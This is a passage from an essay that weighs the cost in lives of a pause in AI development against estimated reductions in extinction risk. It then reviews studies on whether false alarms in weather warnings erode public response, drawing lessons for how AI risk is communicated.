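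The decision rule can be applied roughly to a one-year pause in AI development. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people would die during the year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If AI would otherwise have saved them all, the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points to be worth it, counting only people now living. In the forecasting tournament's later survey, superforecasters put that chance at 1 per cent if AGI arrives by 2070, and AI experts put it at 6 per cent. The pause would therefore have to remove more than three quarters of the risk on the superforecasters' estimate, or more than an eighth on the experts'.

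This calculation favours the optimist by assuming that AI would end death at once. If AI would save only a tenth of those people, the pause would need to lower the risk by just 0.075 points. Including future generations would favour the pause much more strongly. Bostrom deliberately leaves them out, and acknowledges his own earlier finding that even very long delays could be justified for their sake. A critic in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* said that this omission left the calculation with almost no relevance to policy. That seems too harsh, since people alive now have a stake in the decision.

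It is much harder to estimate how much a pause would lower the risk than how much harm the delay would do. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might stop the careful companies while reckless ones carried on. Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The harm also depends on the kind of pause. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have left existing AI available to drug researchers, so the deaths that Pessimists Archive expected from it would have come only from delays to later systems. An indefinite worldwide ban, enforced if necessary by bombing data centres, would do far more harm and might start a war.

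### Do false alarms make people ignore true ones?

A false alarm does more harm if it leads people to ignore the next warning. This worry underlies the charge that AI safety advocates have cried wolf. Researchers have tested for this effect mostly with weather warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A typical difference in this share between areas (one standard deviation) was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. The study adjusted for other causes, but places where tornadoes are hard to predict may also be more dangerous in ways it did not account for.

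Lim and colleagues found less reason for concern when they surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents' beliefs about how many warnings were false were unrelated to the true rate in their county, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to say they took shelter. But people may not act as they report in surveys, so the casualty figures deserve more weight.

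PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn in which volunteers decided whether to salt a town's roads before a possible frost. They made worse decisions when the advice to salt was very often a false alarm, but slightly lowering the rate of false alarms made no clear difference. Telling them the probability of frost helped more, making them both more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding.

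Nobody has run a comparable test with warnings of extinction, and people get far more practice with frost forecasts. Still, some forecasters in the 2022 tournament discounted fast AI progress because earlier predictions had been wrong, and they did badly. The frost experiment suggests that a researcher who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe should give that number instead of announcing that the end is near. Listeners would then have less reason to feel misled if the catastrophe didn't come.
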